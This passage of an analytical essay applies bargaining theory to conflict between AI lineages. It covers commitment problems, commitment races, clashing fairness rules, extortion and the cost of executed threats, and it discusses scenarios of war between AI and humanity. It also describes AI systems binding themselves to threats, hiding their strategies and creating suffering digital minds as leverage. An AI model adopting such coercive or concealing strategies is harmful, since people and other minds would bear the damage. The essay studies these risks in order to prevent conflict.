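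But B would have no reason to keep the deal. In the second period, B can expect 0.7 from a war, so it will not settle for 0.4. The most A can count on in that period is 0.3. Even if B gives up the whole prize in the first period, the best peace A can believe in is worth 1.3, which is less than the 1.5 from attacking at once. So A attacks, and both end up worse off than under the deal that B couldn't be trusted to keep. This happens even though neither has any secrets and they agree on the odds at every stage.

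Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if the amount one side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than peace would save. In the example, B's expected result from war rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2. If A's chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, B's gain would be exactly 0.2, and a believable peace could just match what A would get by attacking. Large, sudden shifts are therefore much more dangerous than small ones.

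Fearon argues that a declining side may fight to avoid the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans without invading Germany. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. When European powers of earlier centuries acquired territory, they often let their rivals make compensating gains, which made a preventive attack less attractive.

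A first-strike advantage can cause war in a similar way, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose either side wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Each can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize gives both of them 0.6. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a destroyed victim can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself, since rivals have lived for years with the same first-strike advantages. It is more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, so that a small misjudgement about something else is enough to start a war.

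Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give up some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell discusses another model by Fearon, in which the weaker side gives way step by step without war if each transfer of territory changes the odds of victory only a little. Fighting breaks out if a single transfer, such as that of a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly.

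Peace between armed rivals can also be expensive. If A must spend heavily to deter B forever, it may prefer one costly war that might remove the threat. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Lineages that expected to live side by side for thousands of years would have to pay for deterrence for much longer, so they would also gain more from an agreement to disarm, provided that each could check that the other was keeping it.

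### Prizes that nobody can split

Some prizes are hard to divide. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and two lineages might want incompatible things done with the same planet. If each side has an even chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, each would rather fight than give up the prize. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war between rational states but thinks it rarely does, because one side can usually pay the other or concede something on another issue. The sides can also draw lots, as he says Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts.

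Powell goes further and argues that a prize that can't be divided is really a problem of trust. War is a lottery that also causes damage, so both sides would always do better with a lottery that has the same odds and no damage, even if they enjoy taking risks. But the loser of that lottery gets nothing, while going to war would still give it an expected payoff of 0.4. The lottery therefore can't settle the dispute unless something binds the loser to accept the result.

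### What is special about AI lineages

In a paper on war between AI and humanity, Goldstein expects sudden shifts in power for several reasons. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and they may come to improve themselves. Copying would also shift power suddenly, because a lineage that gains a data centre can fill it with copies of its best system almost at once, while a state that wants a larger army has to recruit and train people. Control of a few large data centres could therefore matter in the same way as control of a mountain pass.

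These arguments need some changes when AI faces AI. Humanity would be the declining side in most of Goldstein's scenarios, while two lineages might improve at similar rates and stay about equal. It also matters whether they can predict which side will gain. Suppose two lineages have even odds today, and next year one will have a 90 percent chance of winning, but nobody knows which. Over two periods with a prize of 1 in each, attacking today is worth 0.9 to each side if a war costs it 0.1. Sharing equally today and waiting is worth 1 on average if they also share what peace saves next year, so neither has reason to attack. If one learns that its rival's next model will pull ahead, its calculation is the same as A's in the earlier example, and it may attack before then.

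So more openness could ease one of the two main causes of war and worsen the other. It would reduce the risk that a lineage demands too much because it has misjudged its rival, but it could also reveal a coming shift in power in time for the other side to prevent it by force. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a preventive strike of this kind. Some of what lineages would bargain over is also a source of power. Goldstein's example is an AI system's right to improve itself, where even a limited concession shifts some power.

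Some of the arguments about hidden information also apply to conflict between AI lineages. Goldstein points out that a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win a war, and that there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Both points would also hold for the first conflict between lineages. Developers cannot easily tell from a finished network what strategies it learned in training. A rival lineage might be better at this than human researchers, but it might also be better at hiding its own strategies. Other worries apply only to humans. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI will always be docile and therefore to be almost certain they would win, and two lineages are unlikely to make that mistake about each other.

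Once a war has begun, human armies often limit it by observing boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein thinks that AI and humanity would lack such boundaries, since an AI system may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the same treatment. Two AI lineages would both have data centres and copies, so each could spare the other's in return for the same treatment, but they would have no history of doing so.

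Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with many different architectures, so that they think in very different ways and would find it hard to combine against humanity. The same differences would make it harder for two lineages to understand each other well enough to bargain. This creates a tension for the diversity hedge, because the differences in method that help lineages fail independently may also hinder bargaining between them.

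### Could they prove enough to each other?

Very capable systems might escape these problems because they can do things that states cannot. Clifton describes how an AI system could copy itself and let its rival inspect the copy until the rival was satisfied. He also describes how two systems could build a successor together whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example of shifting power, a successor that controlled the prize could give A all of it in the first period and 0.6 of it in the second, whatever B wanted by then.

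Proof would change the case of hidden costs too. Suppose B can prove what war would cost it. If its cost is low, it loses nothing by proving this, because A then asks for 0.6 and leaves B with 0.4, which is what B would expect from fighting. B gains if A gives it any of what peace saves. If B proves nothing, A concludes that its cost is high and asks for 0.9, and B accepts. Economists call this unravelling, because once the toughest can prove how tough they are, anyone who stays silent reveals that they are less tough. This prevents the war, but a B with a high cost ends up with 0.1, when it might have kept 0.4 if A had been unsure.

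*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) describes a game in which a well-informed AI adviser leaves the defender it is trying to help worse off. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the adviser can publicly prove which. Without the adviser, the attacker does best with a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. With the adviser, a strong defender's strength is proven and the attacker leaves it alone, for a payoff of 3. A weak defender has nothing useful to prove, so the attacker infers that it is weak and launches a major attack, for a payoff of −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. This happens even though the adviser is honest, because it cannot commit in advance to keep quiet when the defender is strong.

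In another of their games, the adviser speaks only to the defender. The attacker expects the defender to be well informed and changes its plan, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. Mattsson and colleagues constructed these games to prove that such cases exist, so the games don't show how common the problem is, and they are about the safety of advice, not war between lineages. The players also cannot bargain, which is why disclosure hurts the weak defender in the first game. A major attack on that defender gives the attacker only 1 more than a minor one and lowers the defender's payoff by 12, so a modest payment would prevent it if the attacker could be trusted to honour the deal.

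Conditional disclosure would protect an agent that shares its secrets, because it reveals them only if the other side has already bound itself to a particular agreement and to not using what it learns in any other way. Clifton gives the example of an agent whose private information includes its chance of winning a war and the details of a secret weapon. The agent would reveal everything in exchange for a lottery with the same odds as the war and a promise not to use the details against it. The two agents could also let copies of themselves examine each other and report back only what the bargain requires.

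DiGiovanni and Clifton proved in 2022 that agents always have an efficient equilibrium available if they can disclose information conditionally and bind themselves to agreements. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone, and it is efficient if no other outcome would make everyone better off. So such agents never have to fight because of hidden information. But they may still fail to reach a peaceful equilibrium, because each has to guess what the others will do.

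The copies must also forget what they have seen. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, give the example of a spy who wants to sell a list of secret agents to the other side. The buyer will not pay without checking the list, and after checking it has no need to pay. Software might be able to prove that it has forgotten something, which people cannot do. Schlegel and Sun propose running the buyer's AI in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that its owner cannot look into and that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The AI would inspect the information and delete it if the two sides failed to agree. They report that such protection slows AI chips by less than 7 percent. They also note that researchers have broken into sealed hardware by studying the timing of its memory use, and a lineage facing a war would have far more reason to try than researchers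 do.

Clifton doubts that these methods would prevent every war. Building a successor that others can inspect may take time and effort, and a lineage that did so could fall behind its rivals. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive war before they are able to design successors, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee how a conflict could arise. Both problems would be worst early in the development of advanced AI, when power may also shift fastest, so the methods could be unavailable when lineages most need them.

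The remaining doubt could last indefinitely. A civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that an observer could discover it only by simulating what the civilisation would do in many situations. Even then, the observer might not be able to tell whether the information the civilisation supplied was real. This seems less serious when there is a wide range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, since a rough estimate is then enough. It matters more if war would destroy little, because that range is then narrow.

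Partial progress could also make things worse. Clifton warns that lineages whose commitments became somewhat more believable might make more threats and so carry out more of them. Even perfect proof and fully binding treaties would come too late for two lineages that had each already committed to taking 60 percent.

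## How can the power to make binding commitments cause conflict?

Two lineages can bind themselves to incompatible demands even if neither has a secret and neither is about to overtake the other. As in the energy example, each gains by binding itself first. This can lead to a commitment race, in which parties hurry to bind themselves to demands before the others do. If both lineages do so at once, both lose.

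### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose every action by its expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They will also give in to believable threats, because once the other side has bound itself, giving in usually does them less harm than resisting.

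The game of Chicken shows why the power to make binding commitments leads to a race to commit first. Two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other wins, because the other must now swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

An AI agent might learn what its rival will do by reading the rival's code or reasoning about how it thinks. So an agent commits first if it binds itself before it learns of the rival's commitment, even if it doesn't act earlier in time. Kokotajlo points out that agents would do better as a group if they learned more about the world and one another before committing, but each can gain by committing early, when it knows less. A system that later becomes very wise might therefore make its most important commitments while it is still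 immature.

Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might be different. Few people could bind themselves to lifelong revenge just by deciding to, but an AI system might do it by changing its code, and others could find that commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may also restrain them less. A child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, but this reason to refuse matters less if a single threat can do enormous damage. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, though he would not be surprised if solving bargaining mattered even more than giving AI the right values.

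### Betting that the other side will ask for less

An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simple example. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. The successors inherit the commitment, so it outlasts the systems that made it.

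To see why they might take this risk, suppose that each can demand either 0.4 or 0.6 of the resource, and that both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 1. An agent that demands 0.4 always gets it, while an agent that demands 0.6 gets it only if the other demands 0.4. If q is the chance that the other demands 0.6, then demanding 0.6 yields 0.6(1 − q) on average, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below one third.

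If two agents each estimate q at a quarter, both expect 0.45 from the larger demand. Both make it, and both get nothing. Each calculated correctly but was wrong about the other and could not check in time.

The temptation to make the larger demand depends on how bad a clash would be. If a clash leads to a fight like the one in the energy example, which left each side with 0.35, the larger demand is better whenever q is below 0.8. If a clash is as bad for each side as losing the value of the whole resource, the larger demand is better only when q is below one eighth. The prospect of a terrible conflict therefore makes agents more cautious, but an agent that is confident enough of avoiding a clash will still risk one.

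### Two sincere ideas of a fair split

The agents could avoid a clash by each asking for half, but agents with different values may disagree about what counts as an equal share. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every unit equally. B's utility (a measure of how good an outcome is by B's standards) is the square root of the number of units it gets, so B gets half of its maximum utility from only 25 units.

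One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which Tomasik used for the ecologists and welfarists. It maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If A gets x units, that product is x × √(100 − x), which is largest when x = 2(100 − x), so A gets about 66.7 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. A's fraction is x/100 and B's is √(100 − x)/10, so A gets about 61.8 units. An equal split of the units gives A 50.

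*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes other rules that compare the two sides' utilities directly. A utilitarian rule maximises the total, and an egalitarian rule makes the worse-off side as well off as possible. These rules need a common scale for the two utilities, and it is unclear where two lineages with different values would get one. The table shows what happens if we multiply B's utility by ten, so that having everything is worth 100 to B, as it is to A.

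| Rule | A's units if B's utility is √units | A's units if B's utility is 10 × √units |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Equal units | 50 | 50 |
| Utilitarian | 99.75 | 75 |
| Egalitarian | 9.5 | 61.8 |

Each side could sincerely defend a rule that favours it. A can argue that it should get more because extra units do more for A than for B. B can reply that it should not have to accept less merely because it is easier to satisfy. Suppose A binds itself never to take less than its share under Nash's rule, which is 66.7 units, and B binds itself never to take less than its share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which is 38.2. Their demands total 104.9 units, which exceeds the amount available by fewer than five units, but neither can back down, so they fight.

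Kokotajlo imagines a similar disaster in which two AGIs think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war, although each had only meant to protect itself.

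In this example, the disagreement comes entirely from the difference in values. If A and B both valued every unit equally, or if both had square-root utility, the first three rules would all give them 50 units each. Unequal strength can also cause such a dispute. Suppose both value every unit equally, but A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war in which each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units. A gets 80 units if they equally split the 20 units saved by avoiding war, but 50 if they split everything equally.

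### Agents trained to be fair in different ways

Two companies might separately train AI systems to negotiate for them and build a different idea of fairness into each. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. In their simplest example, two people want to attend a concert together and must choose between Bach and Stravinsky. Bach is worth 4 to the first person and 1 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going to different concerts is worth nothing to either.

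Bach gives the larger total payoff, while Stravinsky gives more equal payoffs. A fair coin toss between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. No other odds give a larger product of the two payoffs, so Nash's rule selects the fair toss. If Bach were worth 3 to one person and 2 to the other, and Stravinsky the reverse, every rule that treats the two people impartially would select a fair coin toss.

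Stastny and colleagues trained simple programs and small neural networks to play repeated games. Some games had one obvious way to cooperate, but players could gain by cheating. Others had several ways to cooperate, which favoured different players. When the researchers paired agents that had trained separately, the agents typically cooperated in the games with one obvious way to do so. In the other games, they did slightly worse if they had trained with the same fairness rule and much worse if their rules differed.

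In one game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to collect some coins together, which benefited one player more than the other, and each could collect certain other coins alone. One fairness rule maximised the players' total reward, and another maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. A score of 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of the rules, and 0 meant cooperation had failed completely. Two players that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that penalised inequality scored 0.95. When the first player maximised the total and the second penalised inequality, the score was 0.12.

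When the players swapped rules, the score was 0.92, probably because each rule favoured the player using it in the first pairing and the other player in the second. If so, different ideas of fairness are most dangerous when each side holds the idea that favours it, and developers have an obvious reason to give their negotiating agents that idea.

The agents in this game cooperated until they detected cheating, then punished it. They sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to follow a different fairness rule for cheating and punished the partner. This resembles, on a very small scale, Kokotajlo's story of two AGIs with different ideas of bullying.

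Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a set of acceptable rules. Such an agent checks whether its partner is following another fairness rule. If so, it picks again at random from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating. When the second player in the bad pairing used this approach, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69. In the repeated concert game, agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no rule in common.

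But others can exploit flexibility. An agent that accepts either rule will end up following the one that penalises inequality whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that rule. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental, because a policy that works well with many different rules gives some partners a reason to insist on their own. Their agents also knew exactly how much the other valued each outcome, and real rivals could disagree about that too.

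### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved in 2022 that agents with the right abilities always have a peaceful equilibrium available. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how such agents might still fail to reach one. In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, each commit to a program that decides what the agent will demand and what it will do if the demands clash. Each program can take the other into account. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually accept this, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

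The interaction has two phases, separated by T, the first time at which both agents know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the agents bargain by reporting their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would, which might mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

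Agents make most of their strategic choices before T. An agent can commit immediately to a single program, or it can make a partial commitment that only limits which programs it may choose later. For example, it might hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or publish a rule that it will always bargain impartially. Partial commitments let an agent influence its rival early while leaving some details open until it has learned more.

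Alice can also block herself from learning what Bob has committed to. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is bound to it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to change what she does. If she shows him that she can't see his commitments, he has less reason to make that demand. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob may do the same for the same reason, and each would then commit without seeing what the other had done.

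The model assumes that all commitments are fully believable and that neither side has private information of the kind Fearon described, so it shows that demands can clash even without the two main causes of war in the previous section. It includes only two agents, so it leaves out the reputation a lineage might earn among other rivals. It also leaves out the choices of human developers.

### Why the agents may not reach an equilibrium

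Game theorists usually expect rational agents to reach an equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the game with demands of 0.4 and 0.6, each agent demands 0.6 one third of the time, so they clash in one game out of nine. The two agents that each put the chance of the other demanding 0.6 at a quarter were not in equilibrium. Both demanded 0.6, so they were certain to clash.

DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that agents may choose to stay ignorant of facts they need to reach an equilibrium. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that both sides trust, and Bob could read it before choosing his own. Reading it would let him avoid a clash, but Alice may have written it to demand more if he looks first, because an agent that looks first is probably planning to adapt to what it sees. Bob must choose between reading the program, which gets him a safe but poor deal, and making a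 blind demand that might get him a better one. With the earlier numbers, reading is like settling for 0.4, so Bob would rather stay ignorant if he thought Alice less than one third likely to demand 0.6.

DiGiovanni doubts that more capable agents would have good enough evidence to predict each other well. Alice could study Bob's past bargains, but he may have changed his mind, and the stakes may have been much lower. She could assume that he reasons as she does, but rational agents may fall into several clusters and be able to predict only members of their own. Two copies from one lineage would probably belong to the same cluster, but two lineages with different histories might not, even if both were very intelligent.

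For the same reason, a shared decision theory may not be enough. If Alice and Bob were sure that they reasoned almost identically, each could expect the other to make a modest demand if it made one itself. But two agents can follow the same theory and still describe the situation differently or notice different evidence. DiGiovanni claims only that rationality doesn't guarantee compatible demands, not that clashes are inevitable or that rational agents must risk them.

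### Commitments with an escape clause

An agent could commit to demanding 60 percent, but to accept 40 if it finds that its rival has made an incompatible demand. If both did this, they would never fight over two demands of 60. But the Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an agent might refuse to include this exception, because a rival that knows about it can safely make a high demand and wait for the agent to back down.

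The escape clause therefore creates another game of Chicken, in which each agent chooses between a firm demand and a revocable one. Suppose that two firm agents get nothing and two revocable ones get 0.5 each. If one is firm and the other revocable, the firm one gets 0.6 and the revocable one 0.4. If q is the chance that the other agent is firm, a firm demand has an expected value of 0.6(1 − q) and a revocable one 0.5 − 0.1q. The firm demand is better only when q is below one fifth, compared with one third in the original game, so escape clauses reduce the temptation to risk a clash but don't remove it. The Center proposes looking for safe Pareto improvements, which would make a clash less harmful without requiring either side to change its demand.

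### Deciding as if from an earlier point of view

Some decision theorists hope that updateless agents would have no need to race. An updateless agent does what would have looked best before it received its latest information. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for 100 dollars. On tails, it gives you 1,000 dollars, but only if it predicts you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying seems to gain you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 450 dollars on average, so an updateless agent pays.

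An updateless agent could decide in advance that learning about a rival's commitment to a demand would not change its behaviour, so it would have no reason to avoid the information. If its rivals could predict this, they would have less reason to bully it.

An updateless agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had at the start. Making its choice depend on the rival's demand helps it avoid a fight, but a rival that anticipates this can exploit it. Ignoring the demand prevents that exploitation but risks a fight if the rival also refuses to back down. An agent that initially thinks its rival is probably timid may therefore commit to a high demand, whatever it learns later. Two such agents would fight even if both discovered their mistake in time to change course, because neither would act on the discovery. Kokotajlo accordingly compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at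 once.

An agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore. Either what it learns can affect that decision, in which case a rival may be able to exploit the agent, or it can't, in which case the agent has already committed itself. A partly updateless agent could respond to only some kinds of information, but it would need good judgement about which kinds were safe to respond to, and different lineages might judge differently.

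### Would a superintelligence find the answer easily?

The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents have no reason to rush to commit, because an agent can think for as long as it likes provided it commits before examining its rival's commitment. It can also make its punishment depend on how badly the demands clash, so a small error doesn't cause a total war.

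Suppose two sides each demand 51 percent of a pie without knowing the other's demand. Each side's rule is to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, and then to destroy another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment shrinks the other side's share, which triggers more punishment, until each side has 47 percent. The demands exceeded the pie by 2 points, and the punishments destroyed 6. Without the extra punishment, an agent would be sure to keep 49 percent, so it would lose nothing by demanding 70 in case the other side had asked for only 30.

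Under the same kind of rule, two demands of 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent instead of nothing. This also makes the larger demand more tempting. In the earlier game, that demand would now be better whenever the chance of a clash was below one half, rather than one third. A milder punishment reduces the damage from each clash but may make clashes more frequent.

Random refusal could also limit the damage. In the earlier division of 100 units, suppose B thinks A should get 61.8, but A demands 66.7. B could accept with a probability just below 61.8/66.7, or about 93 percent. A would then expect slightly less than 61.8 units from its demand, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than B thinks fair. If A sincerely believes in its own rule and won't change its demand, they still fight about 7 percent of the time. This is much better than certain war, but it works only if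 A hasn't bound itself to punish refusal even more harshly.

Within days of publishing the 2025 essay, its author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw. The argument relies on agents refusing to give in to a rival that has bound itself to an extreme demand. But an agent might do better by making an exception for any rival that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. Giving in to such a rival seems to have no downside, because the exception can't have encouraged the demand. If many agents reason this way, a rival that makes an extreme demand early, without knowing it will succeed, can get what it demands, and the race may begin again. The author still thinks graduated punishment could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

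Greater intelligence will not necessarily solve the problem, because the rivals become more intelligent too. A Go program that improves can beat humans more easily, but it gains no advantage over a copy of itself. More capable lineages would be better at coordinating, but also at getting a little more than the other side was willing to give. Kokotajlo adds that an AI system may have to choose whether to commit before it is superintelligent, since the pressure to commit is strongest while it might still influence its rivals.

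## Why are threats between value systems so costly?

In the earlier example, A threatens to poison B's forest only because B cares about it and A doesn't. Two lineages that want the same energy can fight whether or not their values differ, but this kind of threat depends on the difference in values, so it is a downside of the diversity hedge.

### Offers, threats and self-defence

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, by Tobias Baumann, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have 10,000 dollars. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's savings but costs her 500 dollars, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her 1,000. Together they would have 9,500 dollars if she pressed it and 20,000 if she didn't. They are in effect bargaining over the 10,500-dollar difference, much as a buyer and a seller bargain over the gains from a sale.

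Because the payoffs of extortion and trade look the same, Baumann separates them by comparing each with a default, which is roughly what an agent would have done if it had simply pursued its own aims. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default. Extortion is a threat to make the other side worse off than the default unless it hands over something, such as money. Carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too, or at least doesn't benefit it. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it responds to a harmful or uncooperative act by the other side. Most people would call it self-defence if Bob promised to destroy some of Alice's money should she press her button.

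People can disagree about the default, however. Because the alternatives used slightly more resources, Tomasik's factions ran learning programs that suffer. Paying a faction to switch is a trade if it would have run those programs anyway, but a ransom if it started running them only because it knew a rival would pay it to stop. The rival may be unable to tell which, because any faction would claim it had always planned to run them.

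Some practices that almost everyone accepts also count as extortion under this definition. For example, an entirely selfish person would by default walk past someone in an emergency. A law that punishes him for this threatens to make him worse off than the default unless he helps. Most people are better off with such a law, so Baumann suggests that the important question may be whether the average agent benefits from a practice. This would explain why people condemn extortion but accept proportionate retaliation, which helps keep others cooperative. However, a lineage that expects to make threats but never receive them would not have this reason to condemn extortion.

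*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, also distinguishes extortion from brinkmanship, in which one side threatens to wreck a deal unless it gets better terms. The clashing demands for 60 percent of a resource were closer to brinkmanship. Extortion doesn't require a possible deal, so a lineage can't avoid it by keeping to itself.

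### Why indifference makes threats cheap

In Forethought's essay on compromise, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a threat between two people, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will use for purposes he thinks worthless. If he gives in, she wastes resources he could have used well, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

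Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing something good. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) considers these threats less worrying because Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob, for the same sacrifice, by causing a specific harm.

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* offers three ratios for judging whether extortion is likely to work. The first compares what the threatener stands to gain with what it would lose by carrying out the threat. For Alice and her button, this is 1,000 to 500, or 2. The second compares what the target loses by paying with the further loss it avoids. Bob would lose 1,000 dollars by paying and save 9,000, so the ratio is about 0.11. The third compares the harm to the target with the cost to the threatener, which is 10,000 to 500, or 20. Baumann's rule of thumb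 is that extortion works well only if the first and third ratios are above 1 and the second is below 1. If the button cost Alice 5,000 dollars, the first ratio would fall to 0.2. If she demanded 9,000 dollars, the second would rise to 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay.

Differences in values affect these ratios. Suppose lineage A can spend 1 unit of energy on running minds that suffer, and B thinks this as bad as losing 50 units. A demands 4 units from B in exchange for not doing it. If A is indifferent to the suffering, it loses only the 1 unit of energy by carrying out the threat, so the first ratio is 4 and the third is 50. Now suppose A minds the suffering a tenth as much as B does. Carrying out the threat would be as bad for A as losing 6 units, so the first ratio falls to about 0.67, and even this little shared concern makes the threat unattractive. *Risk factors for s-risks*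 (Baumann, 2019) accordingly includes polarisation and diverging values among the conditions that make extreme suffering more likely.

Lineages with unusual values are the easiest targets for threats. If several powerful lineages care about the same thing, a threat against it antagonizes them all, and they may retaliate together. If only one cares, the others may be indifferent. A single aligned lineage among many misaligned ones would be in this position. Baumann points out that general disapproval of extortion would protect such a lineage better than sympathy for its cause, because other lineages could disapprove of extortion without sharing its values.

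Hiding one's values would also help, since a threatener that doesn't know what its target cares about can't choose the most effective threat. But the disclosures that could prevent some of the wars Fearon describes would also help an extortionist choose its threats.

The victims of a threat may have no part in the dispute. They could be animals, or digital minds that A creates on its own computers for the purpose. B can't protect these minds by guarding its own territory, and A can create more as long as it has the energy to run them. In the earlier forest example, by contrast, the damage is limited because A can poison the forest only once.

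### What one percent of resources can do

Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources and spends 99 of them on things worth 1 per unit. It spends the last unit on carrying out threats, worth −*k*, so the total value is 99 − *k*. If bad things count exactly as much as good ones, *k* is 1 and the total is 98, so the threats lower the total by 2 points from the maximum of 100. The total reaches zero at *k* = 99. In MacAskill's example, *k* is 100, and the future is worse than nothing even though 99 percent of its resources were spent well.

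More generally, the future has no net value once the share of resources that goes to executed threats reaches 1/(1 + *k*). That share is half if *k* is 1, a fifth if *k* is 4, and about 9 percent if *k* is 10.

*k* might be large for two separate reasons. Some people believe that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Some bad things may also take fewer resources to create than any good thing that would make up for them. These effects multiply, so if suffering matters 4 times as much as happiness, and a unit of resources can create 5 times as much suffering as happiness, *k* is 20. The second effect may be especially strong for threats, because a threatener will look for whatever its target finds worst per unit of energy, while the rest of the civilisation may use its resources much less efficiently.

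MacAskill estimates in unpublished work that suffering should count between 4 and 10 times as much as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. If the two take equal resources to produce, devoting 1 percent of resources to threats would reduce total value from 100 to between 89 and 95, which is a real loss but far from a catastrophe. A larger share would be catastrophic. At 10 percent, the total is 50 if suffering counts 4 times as much as happiness, and −10 if it counts 10 times as much.

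By the same calculation, a one-in-ten chance that a tenth of all resources goes to threats is as bad on average as a certainty that 1 percent does. Forethought therefore thinks that even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the expected value of a world in which many groups bargain.

### Which moral views lose most

This arithmetic treats value as a simple sum with no upper limit, as linear moral views do. Other views limit how good a future can be, so once a civilisation is good enough, making it bigger adds almost no value. These views are the moral counterpart of satiable values. One version adds up all the good and bad and applies the limit to the total. The other adds up good and bad separately, so once the good reaches its limit, more good can't make up for more bad.

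Forethought asks how good a future would be on each view if executed threats used a small but meaningful share of its resources. It calls a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. The table applies Forethought's answers to a civilisation that has a million units of resources and uses 10,000 on executed threats. For views that limit how much good is possible, the table sets the limit at 100, which 100 well-used units would reach. The middle column assumes the other 990,000 units go to things the view values.

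| Moral view | Value in the example | Is a mostly great future likely? |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good; bad counts equally | 980,000 out of 1,000,000 | Uncertain, because rival lineages may use most resources for other things |
| No limit on good; bad counts 100 times as much | −10,000 | Unlikely |
| Limit on the total; bad counts equally | 100 out of 100 | Likely |
| Limit on the total; bad counts 100 times as much | −10,000 | Unlikely |
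| Good and bad added separately; good stops at 100 and bad at −100 | 0 | Unlikely; the future is worth nothing at best |
| Good and bad added separately; good stops at 100 and bad has no limit | −9,900 even if bad counts equally | Unlikely; the future is probably worse than nothing |

The last two rows are the most surprising. If good things stop counting at 100, a very rich civilisation will reach that limit easily, but a tiny fraction of its resources will also be enough to do the maximum harm. If harm has no maximum, the loss grows with the size of the civilisation while the gain stays the same. So the view that loses most is one that limits how much good can count, sets no limit on bad, and does not let one offset the other.

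This complicates the case for the diversity hedge. Satiable values seemed to gain most from a small but certain share of power, because a small share is enough to satisfy them. That remains true if good and bad things are added into one total and the bad things don't weigh very heavily. If they are totaled separately, a lineage can have everything it needs in its own territory and still find the future terrible because of what happens elsewhere.

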